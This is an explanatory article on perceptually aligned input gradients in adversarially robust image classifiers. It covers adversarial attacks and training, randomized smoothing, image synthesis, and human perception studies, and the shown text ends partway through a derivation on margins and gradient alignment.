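# Perceptually aligned input gradients in adversarially robust classifiers and their explanations

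## Input gradients, adversarial examples and robust training

Perceptually aligned gradients are a property of some neural networks that classify images. A network's input gradient measures how fast its output would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. Drawn as an image, the gradient of an ordinarily trained network looks like noise. The gradient shows the outlines of the object if the network was trained against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker computes to make a network mislabel an image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the effect, and *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) named it. Researchers still dispute its cause.

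### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 dataset, has three colour values per pixel and so 3,072 numbers in all. One can treat it as a single point $x$ in a space of $d = 3072$ dimensions. The network maps that point to one number per class, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

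$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The cross-entropy is near zero when the correct class has almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A standard classifier is a network trained only in this way.

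An input gradient keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. There are three outputs one might differentiate, and they give three different vectors:

- The logit gradient, $\nabla_x z_i$, for one chosen class $i$.
- The log-probability gradient, $\nabla_x \log p_i = \nabla_x z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$, which subtracts from the logit gradient the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities.
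- The loss gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which under cross-entropy is the log-probability gradient of the correct class with its sign reversed.

The important difference is between the logit gradient and the other two. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that one can add any function $g(x)$ to all the logits without changing the probabilities, the loss or their gradients, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. Every logit gradient, however, gains the term $\nabla_x g$, which can be any image. Related attribution methods can have the same problem. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered image network whose heatmaps are badly distorted when computed from logits but unchanged when computed from probabilities.

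Logit gradients are nonetheless common, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for using logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to synthesise an image typical of a class, and noted that a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the logits of other classes. They maximised the logit to keep the optimisation on the class in question, and got poorer images when they tried the probability. Researchers have never settled on one choice, so "the gradient" may refer to different vectors in different papers. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, took the gradient before the softmax, while Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, stated their theory for a network that outputs probabilities.

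### A classifier with four pixels

Simonyan and colleagues used a first-order approximation to justify reading the gradient as a map of important pixels. Close to a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient, so it helps to work through the linear case in full.

A simple example is a linear classifier that labels images of four grey pixels, with values between 0 and 1, as cat or dog. The dog logit is fixed at 0, and the cat logit is $z = w \cdot x + b$, with $w = (2, -2, 1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$. For the image $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8)$, the cat logit is $1.2 - 0.6 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.6$, so the softmax probability of cat is 0.65.

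The gradient of the cat logit is $w$ at every image. The log-probability gradient for cat is $(1 - 0.65)\,w$, or about $(0.71, -0.71, 0.35, 0)$, and if the correct label is cat, the loss gradient is the negative of that. All three lie along one line because there are only two classes and the dog logit is constant. Adding $g(x) = 10x_4$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, but the gradient of the cat logit becomes $(2, -2, 1, 10)$. The largest entry is now for the fourth pixel, which is the only one that doesn't affect the decision.

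The same vector $w$ determines the worst perturbation. To change the label from cat to dog, an attacker must lower $z$ by 0.6. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, the best attack moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. This lowers $z$ by $\varepsilon(2 + 2 + 1) = 5\varepsilon$ and reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.12$. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the change, the best direction is directly against $w$, which has length 3, and the attacker reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2$. These two distances are the image's margin, the distance to the nearest point with a different label, in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms.

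With only four pixels, an attacker has little scope to change $z$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that the damage grows with the number of inputs. If the example had 3,072 inputs with the same mix of weights, whose average size is 1.25, and each input could move by only 0.01, the worst-case change in $z$ would be $0.01 \times 1.25 \times 3072 = 38.4$. If each input moved up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the typical change in $z$ would be about 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in a real linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits shifted by 0.25 per pixel against the weights, although the shift did not visibly resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7.

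### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs for deep networks and called them adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would give an image a label of their choosing, and they succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise was much less effective. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hard for people to read, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

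Most later work fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and examines how much harm an attacker can do within it. The budget is usually measured in one of two norms. The $L_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any single input value, so an $L_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, so an $L_2$ budget allows larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, on pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A common $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels out of 255. Changing all 3,072 input values by that amount gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.7.

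For a deep network no formula gives the worst perturbation, and attackers approximate it by following the loss gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which is exactly optimal for the two-class linear classifier. Projected gradient descent, usually PGD, takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. With an $L_\infty$ budget it runs as follows:

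1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of that gradient's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Project: if a pixel has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

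With an $L_2$ budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change grows longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection shrinks it back to length $\varepsilon$. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a class the attacker chooses instead of raising the loss for the true class.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven 2-level steps. Those steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the budget, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close. Runs from 100,000 random starts around the same image ended with tightly clustered losses and no outliers.

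Adversarial attacks and gradient-based explanations thus both use the input gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez stressed this connection in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), warning that methods for cleaning up noisy gradient images may hide real sensitivity. The linear picture is also approximately right for deep networks. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues report that in most networks the shortest $L_2$ perturbation that changes the label points nearly along the loss gradient.

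### Training for robustness

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are, Mądry and colleagues minimised the average of the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each training image, then updates the weights using the perturbed image and its original label as the training example. In the four-pixel classifier, the cross-entropy loss on a cat is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, and the worst $L_\infty$ perturbation lowers $z$ by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the logit drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.64. Training can reduce this worst-case loss by raising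 $z$ on cats or by shrinking $\|w\|_1$, which means shrinking the gradient.

Adversarial training makes a network only partially robust and lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the large network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unperturbed test images correctly after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly. In this literature, a "robust classifier" is usually an adversarially trained network, and claims of robustness always refer to a stated norm and budget.

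A gradient penalty goes after the gradient directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez revived an idea that Drucker and Le Cun had published in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, and added the squared length of the loss gradient to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \, \|\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\|_2^2 \right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To first order, a small perturbation of $L_2$ norm at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by up to about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so penalising the gradient, like adversarial training, limits the worst-case increase in loss near the image. The approximation can fail for larger perturbations. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalised networks were robust to adversarial examples computed on other networks, but appeared vulnerable when the attacker had access to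 the penalised network itself.

Randomized smoothing changes how a network classifies. One adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the image many times, runs the network $f$ on each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)} \left[ f(x + \eta) \right]$$

Cohen and colleagues counted the class predicted for each noisy copy as one vote, while Kaur and colleagues averaged the softmax probabilities. With either method, the underlying network is usually trained on noisy images first, since it has to classify them. Smoothing is attractive because it comes with a proof of robustness. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and 90% of the votes go to one class and 10% to the runner-up, then no change of $L_2$ length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The theorem therefore rules out adversarial examples within that distance,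 which a failed PGD attack cannot do. Sampling the votes leaves a small chance of error, but one can make it as low as one likes. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues proved for 49% of test images that a smoothed network's label was correct and would stay correct under any change within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. The same network correctly labelled 67% of unperturbed test images.

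### The data manifold and the score

None of these methods includes a description of what natural images look like, but several explanations of aligned gradients depend on the shape of the data. Understanding those explanations requires two more concepts.

Nearly every point in a space of 3,072 dimensions is static. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space, and researchers usually assume that they lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. A circle of radius 1 on a two-dimensional sheet of paper can illustrate this, with the points on the circle standing for natural images. A single number, the angle, fixes a position on the circle. At the point (1, 0), the tangent space is the vertical line that touches the circle there. A step of 0.1 along this line ends at (1, 0.1), about 0.005 from the circle. A step of the same length to the right, perpendicular to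 the tangent, ends 0.1 from the circle. In an image, a small step within the tangent space might thicken a pen stroke or turn a head slightly, while a step perpendicular to it adds a pattern that would not appear in a photograph.

Any input gradient is the sum of a component in the tangent space of the data manifold and a component orthogonal to it. Bordt and colleagues measured how well a gradient fits the data by dividing the length of the tangent component by the length of the whole gradient. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ is the dimension of the input. For their artificial set of handwritten digits, with $k = 10$ and $d = 1024$, that is about 0.1, so a gradient of pure noise would be almost orthogonal to the manifold. They knew this manifold exactly because they had generated the digits from a model with ten adjustable numbers.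 The manifold of real photographs is unknown, so any such measurement on them depends on the model a researcher uses to approximate it.

The score replaces the surface with a landscape. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of natural images, high where images are common and low where they are rare. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image-generating models, defines the score as

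$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, is a vector at each point of the space that points towards more probable images. (It is different from a logit, which some authors call a "class score".) Multiplying the density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm and does not change the score, so one can work with densities whose normalising constant cannot be computed. One can also take the score within a single class, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which for the class dog points towards more typical dogs.

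A two-dimensional Gaussian centred at the origin, with standard deviation 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, has a density shaped like a long, narrow ridge. At the point (1, 0.1), one standard deviation out in each direction, the score is $(-1, -10)$, which points mostly towards the crest and only slightly along it towards the centre. The crest represents the manifold, and narrowing the ridge increases the score's component towards the crest at any point off it.

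## What the gradients of robust classifiers look like and the images they can produce

Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the effect in 2017, while testing gradient penalties on small networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). For networks trained in several ways, they plotted the input gradient of the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and a uniform guess over all classes. The plots showed which pixels would make the network more certain if they became lighter or darker. The penalised networks had smoother gradients, which made more sense as pictures of what the network responds to. When they varied the strength of the penalty on house numbers, the gradients tended to be easiest to interpret in the networks that best withstood a one-step attack.

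Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their adversarially trained networks had gradients only slightly clearer than those of standard networks, whereas in later results adversarial training gives the most striking pictures. The likely reason is that they trained on one-step perturbations mixed with unperturbed images, a weaker method than the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. They also judged the plots by eye and made no quantitative claim about them.

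Ross and Doshi-Velez then followed the gradients to change a digit step by step until the network gave it a label they had chosen. This added noise to the digit when the network was a standard one, but with a penalised network the result often looked more like the chosen digit than the original one. The researchers suggested that attacks on penalised networks might explain what those networks had learned.

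### Loss gradients after adversarial training

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against PGD, using colour photographs as well as characters. They plotted loss gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet regrouped into nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and crab. For the photographs, their only processing was to clip values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescale the rest for display. Earlier researchers had needed more elaborate techniques to get recognisable pictures from standard networks, and such techniques can themselves add structure to the pictures. In the plots by Tsipras and colleagues, the gradients of standard networks had no visible pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks lined up with edges and other features that people notice.

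In a second experiment they started from a test image and ran PGD to raise the loss, with a budget much larger than the one used in training:

| Dataset | $L_2$ budget in training | $L_2$ budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 40 |

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet format, has 150,528 values. An $L_2$ change of 40 spread evenly over these values moves each by about 26 brightness levels out of 255, which is easy to see, while a change of 1 moves each by less than one level.

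The attacked image looked like a noisy copy of the original for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it had features of another class and often passed for a member of it. The attack was untargeted, so it did not specify that class. Blending the original with the final image in varying proportions gave plausible intermediate animals. Tsipras and colleagues compared these to the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They conjectured that the resemblance comes from the min-max problem that both kinds of training solve.

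The images are also evidence, though not proof, that the robustness is real. Some defences only seem to work, because they leave the network with gradients that are useless to an attacker. That is less likely here, because the gradients led to images that looked like another class. Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments exploratory. Their explanation was that robust training makes a network ignore changes that people ignore too. They supported it with a simple model of data containing one reliable feature and many weak ones.

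### Drawing images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a method for generating images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, with an $L_2$ budget of 3 on ImageNet. To produce an image of class $y$ they solved

$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y), \qquad x_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \Sigma_y)$$

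where $x_0$ is a random starting image, or seed. For ImageNet the procedure runs as follows:

1. Shrink the training images of class $y$ by a factor of four, and compute their mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$.
2. Draw a random image from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for label $y$, and move the image a distance of 1 against it.
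4. If the image is now more than 40 from the seed in $L_2$ distance, pull it back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the image has taken 60 steps.

A Gaussian captures only pixel averages and pairwise correlations, so the seed supplies little more than blurred colours and a rough layout. The classifier's gradients have to supply the rest. Since every step is deterministic, all the variety in the results comes from the seeds.

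On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images beat those of BigGAN, then the leading generator, on one standard measure of image quality and lost on the other. The Inception Score runs generated images through a standard classifier and is higher when the predictions are confident for each image and varied across the set. The robust classifier's images scored 259, BigGAN's 233 and real photographs 332. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a standard network, and lower values are better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explained the conflict by noting that their images are in effect adversarial examples. Such examples often work on other networks too, so the standard classifier labels them confidently, which raises their Inception Score. The FID is therefore the fairer measure here. On CIFAR-10,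 BigGAN had the better Inception Score too, 9.2 to 7.5. Still, the robust classifier had not been trained to generate images, and it classified only 45% of ImageNet images correctly.

The same procedure can start from a photograph or a sketch. Santurkar and colleagues turned apples into oranges, summer scenes into winter ones, and hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals. They also painted features such as grass or sky onto part of an image by maximising a single unit in the network's last hidden layer. When they changed one Restricted ImageNet photograph into each of several classes, they allowed an $L_2$ change of 300. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. A budget of 300 therefore hardly limits the change, and those pictures show what the gradients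 can produce when most of the image can be replaced.

Inpainting, the repair of a damaged image, is a stricter test, because most of the picture has to stay as it was. Santurkar and colleagues blanked out a square of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7% of the image, and minimised

$$L(x', y) + \lambda \, \|(x - x') \odot (1 - m)\|_2$$

where $x$ is the damaged image and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the blank square and 0 elsewhere. The first term asks for an image of the right class, and the second penalises changes outside the square. The method needs the label $y$, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged image. Many repairs closely resembled the originals. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the failures into "good" ones, where the new patch differed from the original but fitted the rest of the picture, and "bad" ones, where it was obviously wrong. They showed examples of both kinds rather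 than counting them. The good failures are what one would expect from a gradient that carries information about the class and none about the particular missing pixels.

For super-resolution, they enlarged a small image crudely, then adjusted it to raise the probability of its class while keeping it close to the original enlargement. On Restricted ImageNet images shrunk eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, was 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for ordinary bicubic enlargement, or only about 5% less squared error. The visible improvement was larger and was concentrated in the parts of the image that identify the class.

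### The same effect under randomized smoothing

All of these networks had seen adversarial perturbations, or a penalty on their gradients, during training. One might suspect that PGD draws good pictures on a network because PGD took part in training it. Kaur and colleagues tested whether the effect survives without adversarial training, and modelled their experiments on those of Santurkar and colleagues. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. From a photograph or a Gaussian seed, they then climbed the average logit of a target class $t$ over noisy copies of the image. They estimated the gradient from 20 noise samples at each step:

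$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla_x z_t(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.5^2 I)$$

After 300 steps within an $L_2$ budget of 40, the smoothed network's images had recognisable features of the target class. A standard network given the same budget produced a grainy version of the starting photograph. The smoothed network's images often lacked a coherent overall structure, and one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

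Kaur and colleagues compared networks smoothed with noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. At 1.0 the procedure tended to produce a single, coherent instance of the target class, while at 0.25 it scattered bits of the class around the image, such as separate eyes or patches of fur. The effect therefore grew with robustness in this comparison.

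Kaur and colleagues also tried a base network that other researchers had adversarially trained for smoothing. It had much better certified accuracy than the one trained on noise alone, but they saw no large difference in image quality. The choice of objective mattered more. Increasing the average logit gave more convincing images than reducing the cross-entropy loss, which Santurkar and colleagues had used. Comparing two networks by their images therefore requires using the same objective for both.

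Kaur and colleagues concluded that aligned gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. Two or three training methods are too few to establish that, but their result does rule out the suspicion that only PGD training produces aligned gradients, since they trained their main network without adversarial perturbations.

### Tracing, drawing and averaging

Researchers use "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean more than one property. In Tsipras and colleagues' plots, a gradient computed once, at one image, has visible structure where the object is. Kaur and colleagues defined the term to mean that an image comes to resemble a class when one follows the gradient for that class over many steps. This second property depends on the gradients at every point along the way, including points far from any photograph.

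An input gradient can trace the object in an image without being able to draw a new one, and the reverse is also possible. If a logit were half the squared length of the image, $z(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, its gradient would be $x$, an exact copy of the image, and following it would only make the image brighter. A linear classifier's gradient is the same at every image, so it cannot trace the object in a particular one, but if the weights look like a 3, following the gradient will draw a 3 on any image. The gradients of adversarially trained networks can do both, which is part of what an explanation has to account for.

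Averaging over noise is a third matter. SmoothGrad, a popular technique from 2017, takes an ordinary network, computes its gradient at many noisy copies of an image and averages the results into a cleaner map. The averaged gradient of a logit is exactly the gradient of the averaged logit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[\nabla_x z_t(x + \eta)\right] = \nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[z_t(x + \eta)\right]$$

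The cleaner map correctly describes the smoothed logit, which is a different function from the network's original logit. A network that classifies each image once, without noise, can still be sensitive to pixels that the map no longer highlights, as Ross and Doshi-Velez warned. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the noise is part of the classifier.

Kaur and colleagues average gradients over noise samples, as SmoothGrad does, and this averaging within each step improves their images but is not essential. They varied the number of samples from 1 to 75. With one sample, the images were somewhat less developed (a terrier had fewer ears, for example), and beyond 20 samples they changed little. This does not fully rule out averaging as the source of the images, because using fresh noise in each of the 300 steps also produces some averaging across steps.

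### Tests on people

Most of these findings rest on the researchers' own impressions of the images, but a few groups have tested on people whether the gradients match human perception.

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran a pilot study in which 11 participants each saw 30 adversarially altered digits, without the original labels, and entered the most and second most plausible readings. On MNIST, participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible reading for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network and 2.0% of those made with a standard one. On house numbers the rates were closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%, so attacks on the standard network already misled people there. The differences in how often participants found the network's mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, neither of which is significant by the usual threshold. The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

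Gaziv and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 119 people recruited online. They perturbed photographs from the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet using four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained with $L_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine categories. Random perturbations below an $L_2$ size of about 30 barely affect human recognition, so they tested whether perturbations of that size or less would affect it more when they used a network to choose the direction.

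Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations of size 30, computed with a robust network trained at a perturbation budget of 3, made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect. When the robust network's perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. As a control, the researchers blended in real photographs of the target category within the same size limit, and this did not change people's answers.

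The result held for photographs from the internet and social media, where people reported the target category 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The network trained at a budget of 1 agreed less well with people than the one trained at 3. The network trained at 10 agreed with people about as well as the one trained at 3, but its changes disrupted human judgements less for a given size. Networks trained with an $L_\infty$ budget had a significantly weaker targeted effect than those trained with an $L_2$ budget.

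These results don't show that robust networks and people have the same weaknesses. A change of size 30 is ten times the largest perturbation used to train the most effective network, and amounts to about 20 brightness levels per colour value. It also took a perturbation roughly twice as large to disrupt people as much as a second network of the same type. Participants had to pick one of nine animals, so they couldn't report seeing, for example, a dog with some odd feathers.

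There is also some evidence at smaller perturbation budgets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. The attacks stayed within the common $L_\infty$ budget of 8 levels out of 255, and the successful ones quite often changed what people saw too. Human observers overwhelmingly labelled one altered image of a house as a road, as the classifier did. Benchmarks count such a case as a failure of the classifier, on the assumption that so small a change cannot alter what an image shows.

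Robust gradients might be used to help people classify images correctly, as well as to mislead them. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to raise the logit of the correct class in photographs of 16 kinds of animal. People classified the altered photographs more accurately, and their accuracy increased as the $L_2$ budget rose to 20. Ordinary methods of adjusting lighting and contrast did not help, although they changed the images more. People also made fewer mistakes on images when the correct class had a high logit in the original images.

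Talbot and colleagues then used the altered images to teach novices to tell apart moth species, skin lesions or samples of colon tissue. Training moved from easy, strongly enhanced images to harder, less enhanced ones. On new, unaltered images, the novices' accuracy above chance was 33 to 72% higher than that of a control group, and their training took 20 to 23% less time. The network had learned features that people could also learn to use, such as the distinctive wing spots of one moth, which grew larger in the enhanced images. The main comparison combined the enhancement with an easy-to-hard order of images, so it does not show how much the gradients contributed on their own.

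However, the more recent *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested people online and concluded that a robust network does not necessarily categorize images as people do. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because a robust network's gradients may lead to images that people reclassify as intended, while the network still sorts many other images differently from people.

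The experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Gaziv and colleagues, and Talbot and colleagues all tested people on images made by following gradients, not on the gradient maps themselves. There is much less human evidence for the claim that a robust network's gradient traces the object.

### Recent uses in generation and explanation

Image generators have improved so much since 2019 that classifiers are no longer needed to generate images from scratch. Robust classifiers are instead used to correct or steer other models. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses one to improve flow matching, in which a network gradually turns random noise into a realistic picture. Small errors build up along the way, but running the same flow backwards from real photographs gives intermediate images from which the flow leads back to real photographs.

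Bojan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell these backward images from the ones the flow produces going forward. During generation, they corrected the current image by adding the gradient of the classifier's log-probability of "backward". On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. The uncorrected model needed about 134 network evaluations to reach 3.58, while the model with one correction needed 42. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients became unstable, and further corrections no longer helped consistently. A network trained directly to estimate the score did slightly better than the classifier, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction.

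Robust classifiers are also used for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change in an image for a classifier to give it a different label, such as dog instead of cat. Searching for a counterfactual image is mathematically almost the same as an adversarial attack, and on a standard classifier it tends to produce an invisible perturbation that explains nothing. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain standard classifiers, so they could not replace them with robust ones. Instead, they used a robust ResNet-50 to measure distance.

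One method searches for a path of images from the original to one that the standard classifier labels as the target. An image generator produces every image on the path, which initially leads to a real example of the target class. The method measures the length of each step by how much it changes the robust network's internal activations. It first shortens the path under this measure, then moves the end point back towards the original for as long as the standard classifier still gives the target label. It uses gradients of the robust network's internal features, not of its class outputs.

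On a dataset of animal faces, the resulting images had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods, and were also closest to the originals on a standard measure of perceptual similarity. The margins were often wider on measures that rely on robust networks. The results on the standard measures are more convincing, because the robust-network measures favour a method built on the same kind of features, even though Zaher and colleagues used a different robust network to compute the distances in one of their two evaluations.

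## The view that a larger margin makes gradients resemble the image

Robust training moves the decision boundary away from the training images. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that this alone could explain why the gradients resemble the images, because the further an image lies from the boundary, the more its gradient has to resemble it. They proved that this holds exactly for the simplest linear classifiers.

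### The linear case

Suppose a classifier has two classes, no bias, and a single output $f(x) = w \cdot x$ whose sign gives the label. The gradient of $f$ is $w$ at every image. As with the four-pixel classifier, the shortest perturbation that brings $f$ to zero runs along $w$, and the margin is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\| \, |\cos \varphi|$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. A cosine is at most 1, so the margin can't exceed the length of the image, and it reaches that length only if the gradient is a multiple of the image.

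Take the two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. With weights $(1, 0)$, which have length 1, the output and the margin are both 3. With weights $(3, 4)$, which have length 5, the output is 25 and the margin is $25/5 = 5$. This is the largest possible margin because the boundary of a linear classifier without a bias passes through the origin, and a line through the origin is furthest from $x$ when it is perpendicular to $x$. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so that gradient can't match them all. A deep network's gradient might match each image, since it differs from one image to another.

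Etmann and colleagues turned the formula into a measure they called alignment. For an image that the network assigns to class $i$, it uses the gradient of that class's logit:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla_x z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x)\|}$$

This is the length of the image's projection onto the gradient. In the linear example it equals the margin. If the image has length 1, and both the image and the gradient have a mean of zero, the projection's length is the absolute value of their correlation.

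### Splitting a logit into two parts

No formula gives the margin of a deep network, so Etmann and colleagues used a linear approximation. They divided the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's by the length of that gap's gradient, and took the smallest result over all rivals:

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|}$$

This linearised margin would be exact if the network were affine (linear plus a constant) all the way from the input to the boundary. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are affine in pieces, but the pieces are usually too small to stretch that far.

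Let $k$ be the rival that gives the minimum, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the gap $z_i - z_k$. The binarised alignment is $\alpha^\dagger(x) = |x \cdot g^\dagger| / \|g^\dagger\|$. Adding the same arbitrary function to every logit can change $\alpha$ but not $\alpha^\dagger$, because the function cancels in the gap.

If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling the image doubles the output of every layer, including the logits. Euler's theorem on such functions then gives $z_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x z_i(x)$. Biases spoil this, but doubling the image and all the biases together still doubles the logits, so one can apply the theorem to both at once:

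$$z_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x z_i(x) + \beta_i(x), \qquad \beta_i(x) = \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial b_m}(x)$$

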